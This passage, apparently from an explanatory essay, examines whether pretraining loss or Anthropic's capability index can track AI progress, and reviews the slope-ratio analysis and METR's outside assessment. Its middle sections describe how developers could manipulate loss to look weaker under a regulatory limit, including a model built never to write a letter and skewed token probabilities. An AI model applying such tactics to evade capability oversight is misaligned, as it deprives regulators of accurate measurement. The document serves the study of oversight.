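A reference source has to measure the same thing as the sources it corrects. A death register and a survey both count dead children. Loss describes only the raw model. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, called the AECI, and 机器之心 gives the following values. (凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same index scores for the four OpenAI models.)

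| Model | Loss, on its developer's scale | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnets gained 10.5 index points in eight months, a rate of about 16 a year, while their loss stayed the same. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points and loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, so a rule limiting AI models by their loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

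Reinforcement learning explains the pattern, because it raises capability after developers have measured the pretraining loss. Pachocki points out that reasoning at length doesn't lower perplexity either.

Loss can also improve without a matching gain in index scores. The fall in OpenAI's loss has sped up by a factor of four to ten since early 2026, but the Epoch index hasn't sped up nearly as much. In Anthropic's own data, an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

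These cases show why loss can't correct an index in the way registration corrects a survey. Roughly,

> index score = *f*(loss) + gain from later training + benchmark bias

where *f* converts loss into index points. Even if *f* were known and constant, subtracting it would leave the sum of the last two terms. A growing remainder could mean that reinforcement learning has improved or that benchmarks have become easier to exploit, and an analyst who wants to measure drift needs to know which. In the worked example with two testers, growth and drift were inseparable for the same reason.

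Loss is still useful as a separate source of evidence. Leaked answers to benchmark questions would barely affect a model's ability to predict OpenAI's private source code, so the fall in loss on that code in 2026 is good evidence that pretraining improved. Kaplan values loss for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone as a limit.

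### How the number can move by itself

Even within one company, loss is a steady measure only if nobody changes how it is measured. The unit changes, for example, when a company switches tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the published curve may not adjust for this switch.

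If a tokenizer splits the same text into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so the average loss per token goes up. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for code (an invented figure), GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.859 in the old units. Its improvement on GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of almost nothing, and part of the flat stretch would be an artefact. Loss per character wouldn't have this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord has also wondered whether the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

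The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of test text. If a developer adds more code to its training data, its models will improve faster on code than on novels, and a test made of source code will overstate their general improvement. This is the same problem as training for a benchmark's type of task, and it can arise unintentionally.

Developers are more likely to change a model's loss intentionally once a limit depends on it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to write the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the loss formula would take the logarithm of zero. A subtler version would be hard to notice. If a model gives a probability of one in a million to one token in every thousand, those tokens alone add 0.014 to its loss, about half the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased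 model.

机器之心 reports more ordinary examples from Kaplan. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model's weights towards the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule can worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Adding a second training objective or testing on text in an unfamiliar format can have the same effect. None of this costs the company revenue, since customers don't pay for low loss. A company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results to look weaker on an index of finished models.

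A limit could also reverse the bias. Companies that have a reason to make progress look fast when advertising their models would have a reason to make it look slow under a limit, much as local officials in China had a reason to underreport births.

### Anthropic's own index

The AECI measures finished models, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss leaves out. Anthropic introduced it in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. It uses the S-curve fit of Ho and colleagues. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

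Private benchmarks give the fit far more scores per Claude model and free Anthropic from depending on what other companies publish. But only a few models and tests connect the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with Epoch's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on both scales, but Claude Fable 5, released two years later, has 169.9 on Anthropic's and had 162.5 on Epoch's in September 2026. That implies growth of about 20 points a year on Anthropic's scale and 16 on Epoch's. The difference could come from the mix of tests, the small overlap between the datasets, or units that don't match exactly.

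Comparisons between companies are also less reliable because, according to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the publicly available one. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 179.4, against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, is therefore weak evidence that Claude was ahead. A constant advantage from this wouldn't affect the growth rate of the Claude series.

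The index also shows progress that outsiders would see only later. In August 2026, Anthropic's best internal model in the published series was 1.2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. By November, the lead over the best released model had grown to 6.9 points. Over those three months, the best released score rose by 4.8 points and the best internal score by 10.5. Measuring from the August release to the November internal model would give a rise of 11.7 points, more than either series shows.

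### Growth before and after a date

Anthropic used the AECI to check whether its progress had sped up. It kept only the models that set a new company record, each in its highest-scoring configuration, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen model. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the slope ratio. The scale's arbitrary unit cancels out of this ratio. An error in the link to public data also cancels out, provided Anthropic ran the early Claude models on the internal tests too.

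Anthropic repeated the calculation with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3.

The range is so wide because the later segment is so short. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out about two months before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.5 about four and a half. The table shows the slope ratio for a model that lies some way above an old trend of 15 points a year. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

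| Length of later segment | 3 points above trend | 6 points above | 9 points above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 4.5 months | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The result here depends nearly entirely on Mythos Preview's score, which Anthropic acknowledges was uncertain because most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model. The error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They are probably too narrow, because any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the results would vary only half as much as they would across entirely new sets of benchmarks of the full size.

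Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and the ratio stayed relatively stable. It then refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This is a good test for the kind of false alarm Ho and colleagues found in their simulations. Anthropic's greatest remaining doubt was about the choice of benchmarks. It used the ones it was already tracking, which kept it from picking tests to suit the result, but staff had chosen those tests for their own reasons.

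A slope ratio can't show why progress sped up. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the advances behind Mythos Preview came from human research rather than help from earlier models. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public because the details were sensitive.

### When the measured party holds the instrument

METR has done the only serious outside review of these data. It examined Anthropic's internal information from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed employees (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. It estimated that growth in AECI scores had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated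 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). This is near the bottom of the system card's range and is based on a longer later segment.

METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up, but had no decisive evidence. Readers can't weigh that judgement themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

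For estimating the growth rate of one company's models, an in-house series still has advantages over a collection of published scores. The tester stays the same, weak results count along with strong ones, and the newest models are included. But its errors are harder to find. When OpenAI changed figures in the announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Forlini could compare archived copies. Nobody outside Anthropic could notice if a new internal benchmark happened to suit the latest Claude, or if staff had become better at finding the best configuration. Either would make the bias grow, and hundreds of benchmarks from the same tester wouldn't reveal it.

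Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could rerun a sample of old and new models and check whether the configurations were equivalent. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for measuring loss at all the leading companies. Reporting loss per character would remove the effect of different tokenizers, so the two curves could be compared in height as well as shape. Companies that have kept their old raw models could run them on the same text, extending the common series back to 2023.
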